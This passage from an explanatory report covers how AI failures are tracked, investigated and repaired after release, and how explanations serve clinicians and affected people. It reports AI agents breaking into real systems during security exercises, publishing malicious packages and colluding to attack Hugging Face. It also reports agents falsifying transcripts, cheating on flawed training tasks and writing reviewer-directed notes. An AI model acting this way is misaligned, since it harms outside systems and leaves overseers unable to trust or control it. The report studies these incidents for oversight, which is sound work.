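The published evidence supports that caution. An auditor comparing hundreds of transcripts in two groups can tolerate some false descriptions, because errors that occur equally in both groups do not create a difference. The researchers tracing the replies in Russian could also search the training data before accepting the explanation. But a monitor has to judge one conversation, often while the user is waiting, and a single invented detail could make it block a harmless request or allow a harmful one.

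## After release: tracking updates, investigating failures and making repairs

Engineers' findings from a model's activations or text apply to the version they studied. Companies keep replacing those versions, and a new release can introduce a fault, as Waymo's did in August 2025. The people who look after a system therefore have to find out what each update changed. When something still goes wrong, they have to work out why and make a lasting repair.

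### A better version with new mistakes

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort scans into urgent and not urgent. On 1,000 test scans, the old version makes 100 errors. The new version corrects 60 of them but misclassifies 40 scans that the old version got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
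| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The error rate falls from 10% to 8%, and a company that compares only the totals will report a modest improvement. But the update changed the result for 100 scans, correcting 60 errors and introducing 40 new ones. Radiologists who had learned where the old version tended to fail will keep double-checking the 60 scans that no longer need it, and will trust the system on the 40 it now gets wrong.

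The philosopher Joshua Hatherley calls this problem update opacity. It occurs when experts cannot explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes several ways it can arise. Perhaps nobody kept the records that would explain the change. The records may exist, but in technical documents that a doctor cannot get in time. Or the doctor may have them but find them too technical to use.

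One remedy Hatherley favours is to constrain updates so that behaviour stays the same where continuity matters. An update that corrected 20 of the old errors and introduced none would also leave 80 errors but change only 20 results. But engineers can rarely choose so precisely what retraining will alter. A strict limit on changes could also force them to give up some of the 60 corrections.

Total scores can also hide a fault that nobody thought to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubtful ideas. The company began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI later said that the results of its automated tests and its trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model behaved slightly oddly, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured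 flattery. Since people often like praise, flattery may even improve a model's results in a trial based on which version users prefer.

### Deciding which changes to disclose

Ferrario and Hatherley propose that companies disclose a change when it passes a threshold of relevance. They argue that users will stop reading the announcements if a company announces every change, and will rely on a system that no longer behaves as they expect if it announces none. They also reject halting updates, because the system would gradually stop fitting the conditions in which people use it.

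Before release, the company chooses a set of measurements, m₁, m₂ and so on, which together describe what it means for the system to work properly. They might include accuracy, robustness to unfamiliar data and how well human oversight works. After each update, the company measures again and computes the distance from the values at release. In the simplest version,

Δ = |m₁(now) − m₁(release)| + |m₂(now) − m₂(release)| + …

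and the company discloses the update if Δ exceeds a threshold ε. The rule covers updates that regulators would allow without a new assessment but that may still affect how people should use the system.

Their example is a system that advises emergency doctors on whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and re-evaluate. New firmware on the hospitals' scanners changes the images slightly, so the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Its overall accuracy improves a little, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases change category more often than before. Under the proposal, a banner on the doctor's screen would give the date of the update and warn that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ, while auditors would receive a much fuller record.

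Suppose that four days after the update, a doctor who has not heard about it keeps a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it installed the system, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed. If the hospital had been required to acknowledge a disclosure of the update, there would at least be a record of who knew about it.

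Whether a provider discloses an update depends on which measurements it chooses, and Ferrario and Hatherley leave each provider to justify that choice. In the example of the 1,000 scans, a provider that tracked only the error rate would find a distance of 0.02 and, with a threshold of 0.05, would disclose nothing. The next table adds a second measurement, the share of test results that differ from the original version, and a second update that restores the original behaviour.

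| | Error rate | Results that differ from the original | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| First update | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Second update | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The first update now crosses the threshold. The second does not, although it changes the same 100 results again, and by then the radiologists may have got used to the first. The rule misses the second change because it always compares the system with the version at release. Comparing each version only with the previous one could miss a large change made up of many small updates, each below the threshold, so a provider would need both comparisons.

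Nobody has yet tested whether such notices improve doctors' decisions, and Ferrario and Hatherley leave this to future work. The notices also describe what changed without explaining much about why. Ferrario and Hatherley accept this because they consider an explanation sufficient if it helps someone understand the change well enough to act on it. That is a reasonable standard for a doctor in an emergency, but the engineers who have to correct the 40 new errors need to know more.

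### Comparing two versions from the inside

Model diffing means comparing two versions of a model to find out what changed inside. Anthropic likens it to the "diff" tools that show programmers the 50 lines an update changed, so they don't have to reread a million. A list of changed weights would be much less useful, because retraining usually alters many weights slightly and no single weight has a readable meaning.

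Researchers run the old and new versions of a model on the same inputs and record the activations at the same layer and token. They subtract the old activations from the new ones and average the differences over many inputs to get a direction. They can express this direction in terms of features or neurons they have already labelled, or add it to the activations of a running model to see how the output changes. If an update had made the model flatter people, they would hope to find that features or neurons associated with praise make up a large part of the direction.

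This method would miss the update to the invented bus network from earlier. The update changed only the output's weight on h₁, so h₁ and h₂ have the same values in both versions for any given scene. To find the change, an engineer has to compare how much each unit contributes to the output, which an attribution graph shows. In a large network, changing a weight in an early layer would change activations in later layers, but a thorough comparison should still include contributions.

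Anthropic says that earlier work used model diffing to understand chat models, reveal hidden backdoors and find undesirable behaviours that emerged in training. Researchers often test the method by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether the method finds it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports success with models given extra training on one narrow subject. The researchers ran such a model and its predecessor on random text unrelated to the subject. The differences between the two models' activations at the first few tokens were enough to reveal what the training had been about. When the researchers added these differences to the model's activations, it wrote text that resembled the training data.

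An investigator could learn what an update taught a model without guessing which question to ask it. But planted behaviours are probably easier to find than natural ones. When every training example concerns the same subject, each shifts the activations in a similar direction, and the shift is visible even on unrelated text. A commercial update mixes many kinds of data, so the average difference in activations combines many changes. A natural fault may also appear only in rare situations, which contribute almost nothing to an average over ordinary text.

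Anthropic has released an open-source copy of a model used in one of its auditing exercises, with the planted behaviour included, so outside researchers can try their tools on the same case. Accidental faults that engineers later confirmed by other means would make a harder and more informative test. A good candidate would be a model's tendency to answer English messages in Russian, which Anthropic traced to badly translated training examples.

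### How an investigation proceeds

Sometimes the first sign of a fault is harm to somebody outside the company. An investigation that aims at a lasting repair has five steps:

1. Preserve the exact version of the model, the record of what it received and did, and the software around it.
2. Form a hypothesis about the cause that predicts what would have made the model act differently.
3. Test the hypothesis by changing that one thing, in the input or in the activations, and running the model again.
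4. Repair whatever the test identified as the cause.
5. Recheck the original case, new cases of the same kind and tasks that used to work.

The third step is possible only if somebody can still run the model. Investigators also have to run it many times, because its output is partly random and a single run may mislead them.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, wants independent investigators to be able to take these steps. According to The Decoder, it asks that they be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. For deeper inquiries, METR recommends retraining without parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Two investigations in the summer of 2026 show how much difference such access makes.

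### Anthropic's investigation of its own models

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The exercises required a model to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

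Anthropic first said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Two of the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the individual results it had received during the incident, and the copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said that it was dealing with a real system in only about 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognise the evidence, but during the task it almost always explained the evidence away or ignored it.

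The researchers then replayed the incident from the point just before the model committed to its plan. When they edited the record to include stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, as before. This is strong evidence against the first explanation, since a model that attacked only because it took the target for a simulation should have stopped more often. Adding a line that said outright that the machine was live on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

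Reminders of what the task allowed worked only briefly. When a reminder was the last thing in the text, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When the model had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in 40%. Anthropic suspects that the model's previous actions gave it a kind of momentum.

Questioning the model was less reliable. Soon after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that it might be affecting real systems, but it almost never did so by the time it published the package. It also acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when promised that its answer would stay private, compared with 13% otherwise.

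The researchers read the model's activations with natural language autoencoders and the template lens to find out what it was representing when it acted. The lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. The model's text called the environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The lens found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

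Anthropic considers these results only weakly suggestive. The difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the autoencoder would describe a genuine simulation as real. Some descriptions of the model's answers to questions also included the phrase "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic points out that this may describe an answer in which the model was arguing for its view. The replays, which don't require reading activations, provide most of the support for the new diagnosis.

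They also showed that another incident had a different cause. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of the fictional target, and it wrote openly that the company's website was real. In replays, the model therefore acted against the site about two thirds of the time, with or without added evidence that the company was real. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a direct prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had assumed it had permission, so training models to recognise the real internet would not have prevented its attack.

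In the third incident, an internal research model had recognised a real company's name and broken off its attack. This was less reassuring than it had seemed, because when the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

Anthropic did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5. Milder forms occurred in roughly 2–3% of training episodes but did not become more common as training went on, so training did not obviously reward them. The company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which will initially last eight weeks and include access to staff and further transcripts.

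### The attack on Hugging Face

Also in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited outside investigators. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack.

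Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. This was too much for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The records were also missing a small part of the activity, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents under investigation.

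The investigators also could not question the main model. METR said so in a statement quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), and added that, according to OpenAI, the company's own researchers could not use the model either. OpenAI had quarantined the weights. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, and it may have preserved the evidence, but it also kept the investigators from replaying the model's decisions.

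METR could still establish in detail what the agents did, in what order, and what reasons they wrote down. Its conclusions about their motives are less certain. For example, it found that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored, and less to steal the answers. That may well be right, but written reasoning had also supported Anthropic's first explanation, and replays then undermined it. With access to the main model, the investigators could have told it how the scoring worked and checked whether it still joined the attack.

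Henry observes that METR's report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability", and argues that the model looked unreadable only because nobody had read it. He concedes that the available tools are new and struggle with long tasks. Reading the activations of 1,200 agents in full would have been impractical, but Anthropic's researchers got useful results by focusing on a few turning points. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted or which circumstances drove its decision. Replays can identify those circumstances even when researchers can learn little from activations about what the model was "thinking".

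OpenAI could also examine training, which METR's inquiry did not cover. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Impossible tasks were another factor. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods the longer they worked.

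OpenAI says only that the rewarded cheating "may have contributed", which is appropriate because two things that increase together in training need not be cause and effect. Retraining without the suspect episodes, as METR recommends, would be a much stronger test of whether the cheating was a cause. In one useful intervention, OpenAI ran models with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, and their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. This result identifies conditions that limit the behaviour but doesn't show what caused it.

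### Rolling back and retraining

OpenAI had made a repair before the attack began. In early July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal service. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also deleted messages that agents had been leaving there for one another. The people leading the response did not know why those messages mattered, although another team had noticed some of the activity in late May. The agents were exchanging messages again on 8 July, the day of the rebuild. The repair failed because it addressed the outage but not the agents' behaviour. If colleagues had passed on what they had already seen, the response team could have known about that behaviour without looking inside a network.

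The quickest repair for a bad update is to go back to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Engineers can do this without knowing the cause, and users get back a familiar system, along with its old faults. If the hospital restored the old version of its scan-sorting system, it would remove the 40 new errors but bring back the 60 that the update had corrected.

Companies can roll back training too. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic changed the tasks before resuming from the earlier point, because the same tasks would probably have taught the model the same behavior again.

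In April, Anthropic froze all its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, such as being broken or letting a model earn rewards by cheating. It allowed flagged tasks back only once they were fixed. Some flawed tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that such tasks contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July.

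To test this suspicion, researchers trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested ever did. Flawed training tasks can therefore make a model much more likely to attack outside systems. But Mythos 5 was one of the eight, so the experiment does not establish that such tasks caused its behaviour in the real incident.

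There is more direct evidence for a different repair, which is to train the model on tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason and reward it only for admitting failure. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on such tasks. The company feared that the tasks made the model lazy, and its staff found the version trained without them more usable, so it released that version. It now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers resumed training from a midway point with a broader set of these tasks. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. It had fallen only to 4.1 in the released version, which had started from the same point.

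This is good evidence that the retraining acts on the diagnosed fault, because the two versions share most of their history. However, the scores come from an AI grader and simulated scenarios, which may not capture everything that mattered in the incident.

Anthropic also rechecked its later models. It recreated the security exercise as a simulation and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package. A second test measured how often models tried to get past the limits of their environment during ordinary technical work.

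| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to get past the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Both of the newest models in the table are much better than Mythos 5, but they improve on the older models only in the second test. In the security exercise they do slightly worse, if anything, than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, though Anthropic warns against relying on the exact order. The two newest models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so the rates may overstate how often they would do so on the real internet. Because the models also differ in many other ways, the retest cannot show which repair made the difference.

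Some of OpenAI's repairs resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI is rewarding models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, and teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes planned changes at every stage from pretraining to final audits. The company also expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they can show that the alarm is false. METR's inquiry did not cover these measures, so there is no independent evidence yet on whether they work.

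### Steering and unlearning

Retraining a large model takes time and may disturb abilities unrelated to the fault. If engineers know which activations are responsible, they can instead adjust those activations while the model runs, which is called steering. They may add or subtract a direction, as in the experiments described earlier, or cap an activation at a set limit.

Capping h₂, the unit that responds to the held-up vehicle, would repair the bus network. In the updated version, h₂ outweighs h₁ when the lights are flashing and a vehicle is held up, so the car drives on. If engineers limit h₂ to 0.5, the score in that scene becomes 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the car waits. With a held-up vehicle but no flashing lights, the score is −0.5, and the car still drives on, as it should. With only the lights flashing, h₂ is zero, so the cap has no effect. The repair changes only one decision, which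 the engineers can confirm by checking every possible input because there are so few. In a large network, the same unit might serve thousands of other purposes, which a cap could disrupt.

Steering can also confirm a diagnosis. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, studied a model that gave wrong answers under what they call harm pressure. Turning down a single feature raised its accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. They used a small set of questions and present the work as preliminary, so the feature is a promising explanation for those errors, but turning it down is not yet a proven repair. Steering in random directions as well is a sensible check. Henry recounts that Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random directions neither made the model less aware of being tested nor brought back its misbehaviour, so the effect of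 the chosen directions did not come just from disturbing the network.

A steering repair lasts only as long as the software keeps applying it. After the next update, the same direction may represent something else, and the engineers have to test it again. The repair can also fail when someone attacks it. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) present a public demonstration in which capped activations help a model resist drifting into harmful or flattering behaviour. They invite readers to attack it and say that it is "not unbreakable".

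A company may want a model to lose some knowledge altogether, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. Unlearning methods try to remove such knowledge from a finished model. Afterward, the model may stop answering the dangerous questions but still hold the information. Researchers who examined the neurons of language models found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide knowledge rather than remove it. This fits the earlier finding that a fact is spread over many neurons and that editing one place rarely erases it.

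Testing a repair only by questioning the model would therefore miss many failures. A better test is to train the model a little more on the forbidden subject and measure how fast the knowledge returns. If a few examples restore it, the repair probably never removed the knowledge, and a later update could bring it back by accident.

Anthropic has tried to make knowledge easier to remove with a method called GRAM, which directs what a model learns about a sensitive subject into a separate module during training. In an experiment with four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, deleting a module removed the ability about as well as never training on the subject, and general performance did not suffer. The deleted knowledge was also about as hard to restore with a little malicious training as if the model had never seen the data. An unlearning technique applied after training did worse.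 But developers who use GRAM have to decide before training which knowledge they may want to delete, so it cannot remove a fault that they discover only after release.

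## Who receives the explanation, and what they can do with it

An engineer who learns why a model failed can change the model. Most other people who receive an explanation cannot change the model, but they may be able to take other actions, which require different information.

| Recipient | What they need to know | Methods that could help | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional using the system | Whether to follow its advice in this case | Heatmaps, cited sources, notices about updates | Overrule the advice and report a suspected fault |
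| Person affected by the decision | Why it went against them and what would have changed it | Attributions, counterfactuals, reruns with altered data | Contest the decision or complain to an authority |
| Regulator or auditor | Whether the maker's account of the system is true | Logs, replays, probes, interventions on activations | Demand evidence; a regulator may also order repairs or impose fines |

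### Following wrong advice

Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

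These figures show how strongly wrong advice can sway even experts, but not how often this happens in hospitals, since few real products would be wrong so often. Checking advice takes effort, and when a system is usually right, checking seldom finds an error.

Explanations are supposed to help professionals recognise when an AI system is wrong. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Yet across the explanation methods they tested, half the participants trusted false diagnoses.

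### A trial with a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They randomly assigned 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see AI predictions with or without explanatory heatmaps. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three diseases was to be the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one.

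One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to distrust the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

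| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were about 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat. But even a 7.2-point gain would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

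*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in arguing that explanations can make people worse at detecting errors and that verifying outputs is more reliable. The argument may be right, but the trial is weak support for it. Accuracy fell further without heatmaps, so the trial shows only that they failed to solve the problem.

The heatmaps probably failed because clinicians had to work out too much from them. They had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, connect bone density with age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. A sentence stating that the model relied heavily on age might have worked better, but someone would first have had to discover and verify this.

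### When heatmaps help

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from two randomised experiments. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory looked for defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards. In the other, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All participants saw the AI's score, and about half also saw a heatmap. Both experiments measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on normal and abnormal images.

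| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps helped the workers follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. Radiologists with heatmaps followed more correct predictions but overruled fewer wrong ones. Judging by its accuracy scores, the AI was wrong on only five images in each experiment, so the last row is less certain than the others.

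*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites this work as evidence that explanations help clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Senoner and colleagues draw that general conclusion, but only their factory results support it for both correct and incorrect outputs. The paper also notes that human explanations are often biased too, and that an explanation can give a doctor evidence to justify a decision even if it doesn't fully justify the model's output.

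A simple calculation shows why average accuracy can improve while people catch fewer errors. For a yes-or-no decision,

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × o

where p is how often the AI is right, a is how often people follow it when it is right, and o is how often they overrule it when it is wrong. Suppose the radiologists' values of a and o stay the same for any p. If the AI is right for 90% of patients, accuracy is 79.0% with heatmaps and 70.9% without. In a group of patients for whom it is right only 30% of the time, the figures are 60.2% and 62.1%. A hospital that looked only at the average could therefore miss that heatmaps were harming a small group whom the model served badly.

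The factory workers could check the heatmaps more easily. When a heatmap marks a spot on a circuit board, a worker can look there and see whether a component is missing, but a faint shadow on an X-ray is hard to judge even after a heatmap marks it. Heatmaps may therefore help most when people can assess the marked evidence for themselves.

Results from other studies are also mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Some explanations instead reduced trust in incorrect advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

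*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

### Explanations in text and cited sources

Language models can explain their advice in sentences, but these explanations may not help people reject wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. It found no clear difference in how often people overrode wrong advice, which was 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

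Sources might be easier to check than a model's reasoning. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. For each of 16 questions, 46 physicians gave an answer, saw the assistant's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 correct ones.

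The table covers the cases in which only one of the two, the physician or the assistant, was right at first.

| | Physician saw support in a source | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Assistant wrong: physician kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians were using the sources sensibly, since the assistant was right more often when a source supported its answer. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most physicians gave up a correct one. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign whether a source seemed to support an answer. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it. The result is therefore good evidence that the risk exists, but it gives only a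 rough estimate of its size.

These experiments suggest that a company should test an explanation on cases where the advice is wrong, and report those results separately. A hospital can do the same by occasionally giving staff old cases where the system's advice is known to be wrong. It can also record when doctors overrule the system and who turned out to be right. Doctors can't repair the model, but its maker can use these records to decide where to look for faults.

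### What a legal explanation has to contain

The person affected by a decision can rarely overrule it and usually knows least about the system. Lawyers have long had to decide what such people can demand from human decision-makers. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz et al., 2017) draws on this experience and concludes that an explanation should show how far a particular input influenced the outcome and answer at least one of the questions in the table.

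| Question | How a company could answer it for an AI system | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What were the main factors? | Compute attribution scores | The ranking depends on the baseline |
| Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? | Change that entry and run the model again | Other entries may reveal the same information |
| Why did two similar cases get different decisions? | Swap entries between the cases until the results match | The order of the swaps can affect the answer |

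A company can answer all three by running the model, without reading its activations. This supports Doshi-Velez and colleagues' view that explanations of this kind are usually technically feasible, though sometimes burdensome. They recommend holding AI systems to a similar standard as people for now.

Looking inside the network becomes more important when no one can test the suspected factor by changing a single entry. If a model reads a loan applicant's letter, it might infer their ethnicity from many small details of wording. Rewriting the letter to remove those details would change other things too. A probe could show whether the model represents ethnicity, and an intervention on the relevant activations could show whether that representation affected the decision.

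Explanations take time and money, so society does not demand one for every decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues identify three conditions that usually have to hold before it does: the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing whether it was mistaken would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect a mistake. An investor who loses a client's money may therefore owe the client an explanation, but doesn't owe anyone an explanation for losing only their own.

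The law can also hold people to account without an explanation. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for an injury its product caused, however careful it was. An injured passenger might get compensation without learning anything about the car's network. The payment gives the manufacturer a reason to find the fault but doesn't help it do so.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the company had reached its result, it told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and provided a score that suggested very good credit. A court found this insufficient, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the decision, and the dispute continued.

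A court in Vienna then appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert wanted the company to disclose her data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The company would also have to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year so that CK could check this information.

The Vienna court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of such decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, even if the system is complex. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people could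 not understand it.

According to the Court, it may be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, as the bank in the earlier loan example did with its counterfactual about a debt of £14,000. The Court bases this on people's right to contest an automated decision, which they can hardly do without knowing the reasons for it.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. A plausible story about how such systems usually work would not be enough, nor would a language model's written reasons unless somebody had checked that they matched the computation. CK's case shows why this matters. She received a favourable score, although the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as not creditworthy, and the Court held that the company must explain the difference.

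Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise such secrets. A company that wants to keep information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court still has to settle the dispute.

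A correct explanation may not remain useful for long. Ferrario and Hatherley point to research on how model updates invalidate counterfactual explanations. The loan applicant could spend a year reducing their debt to £14,000, then find that the bank had changed its model and now required £12,000. The original explanation would still be a true account of the first decision, but the applicant might reasonably have taken it as a promise that £14,000 would be low enough.

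### Other rights to reasons

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision when a lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of certain high-risk systems. An affected person can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

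This wording suits decisions to which a human and a model both contributed. If a bank employee rejected a loan after seeing a low score, the applicant could ask how much the score counted and what else the employee considered. The applicant could not learn this from an explanation of the network alone.

In the United States, lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to state the specific main reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The lender usually gives no more than four reasons, such as card balances that are high relative to the credit limits.

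The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders choose which reasons to give an applicant by comparing them either with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark. This is similar to choosing a baseline for Shapley values, which in the loan example determined whether income counted for or against the applicant. Two lenders could therefore both follow the rule and give the same person different reasons.

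A borrower can use such a list to correct an error in their credit record or improve their chances next time. It is less useful for detecting discrimination, because a single applicant cannot see how the lender treated others. Lima and colleagues warned that lists of things the applicant could have done differently can also shift blame from the lender to the applicant. A regulator can compare thousands of decisions and question the choice of model and threshold.

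### What the EU AI Act requires after release

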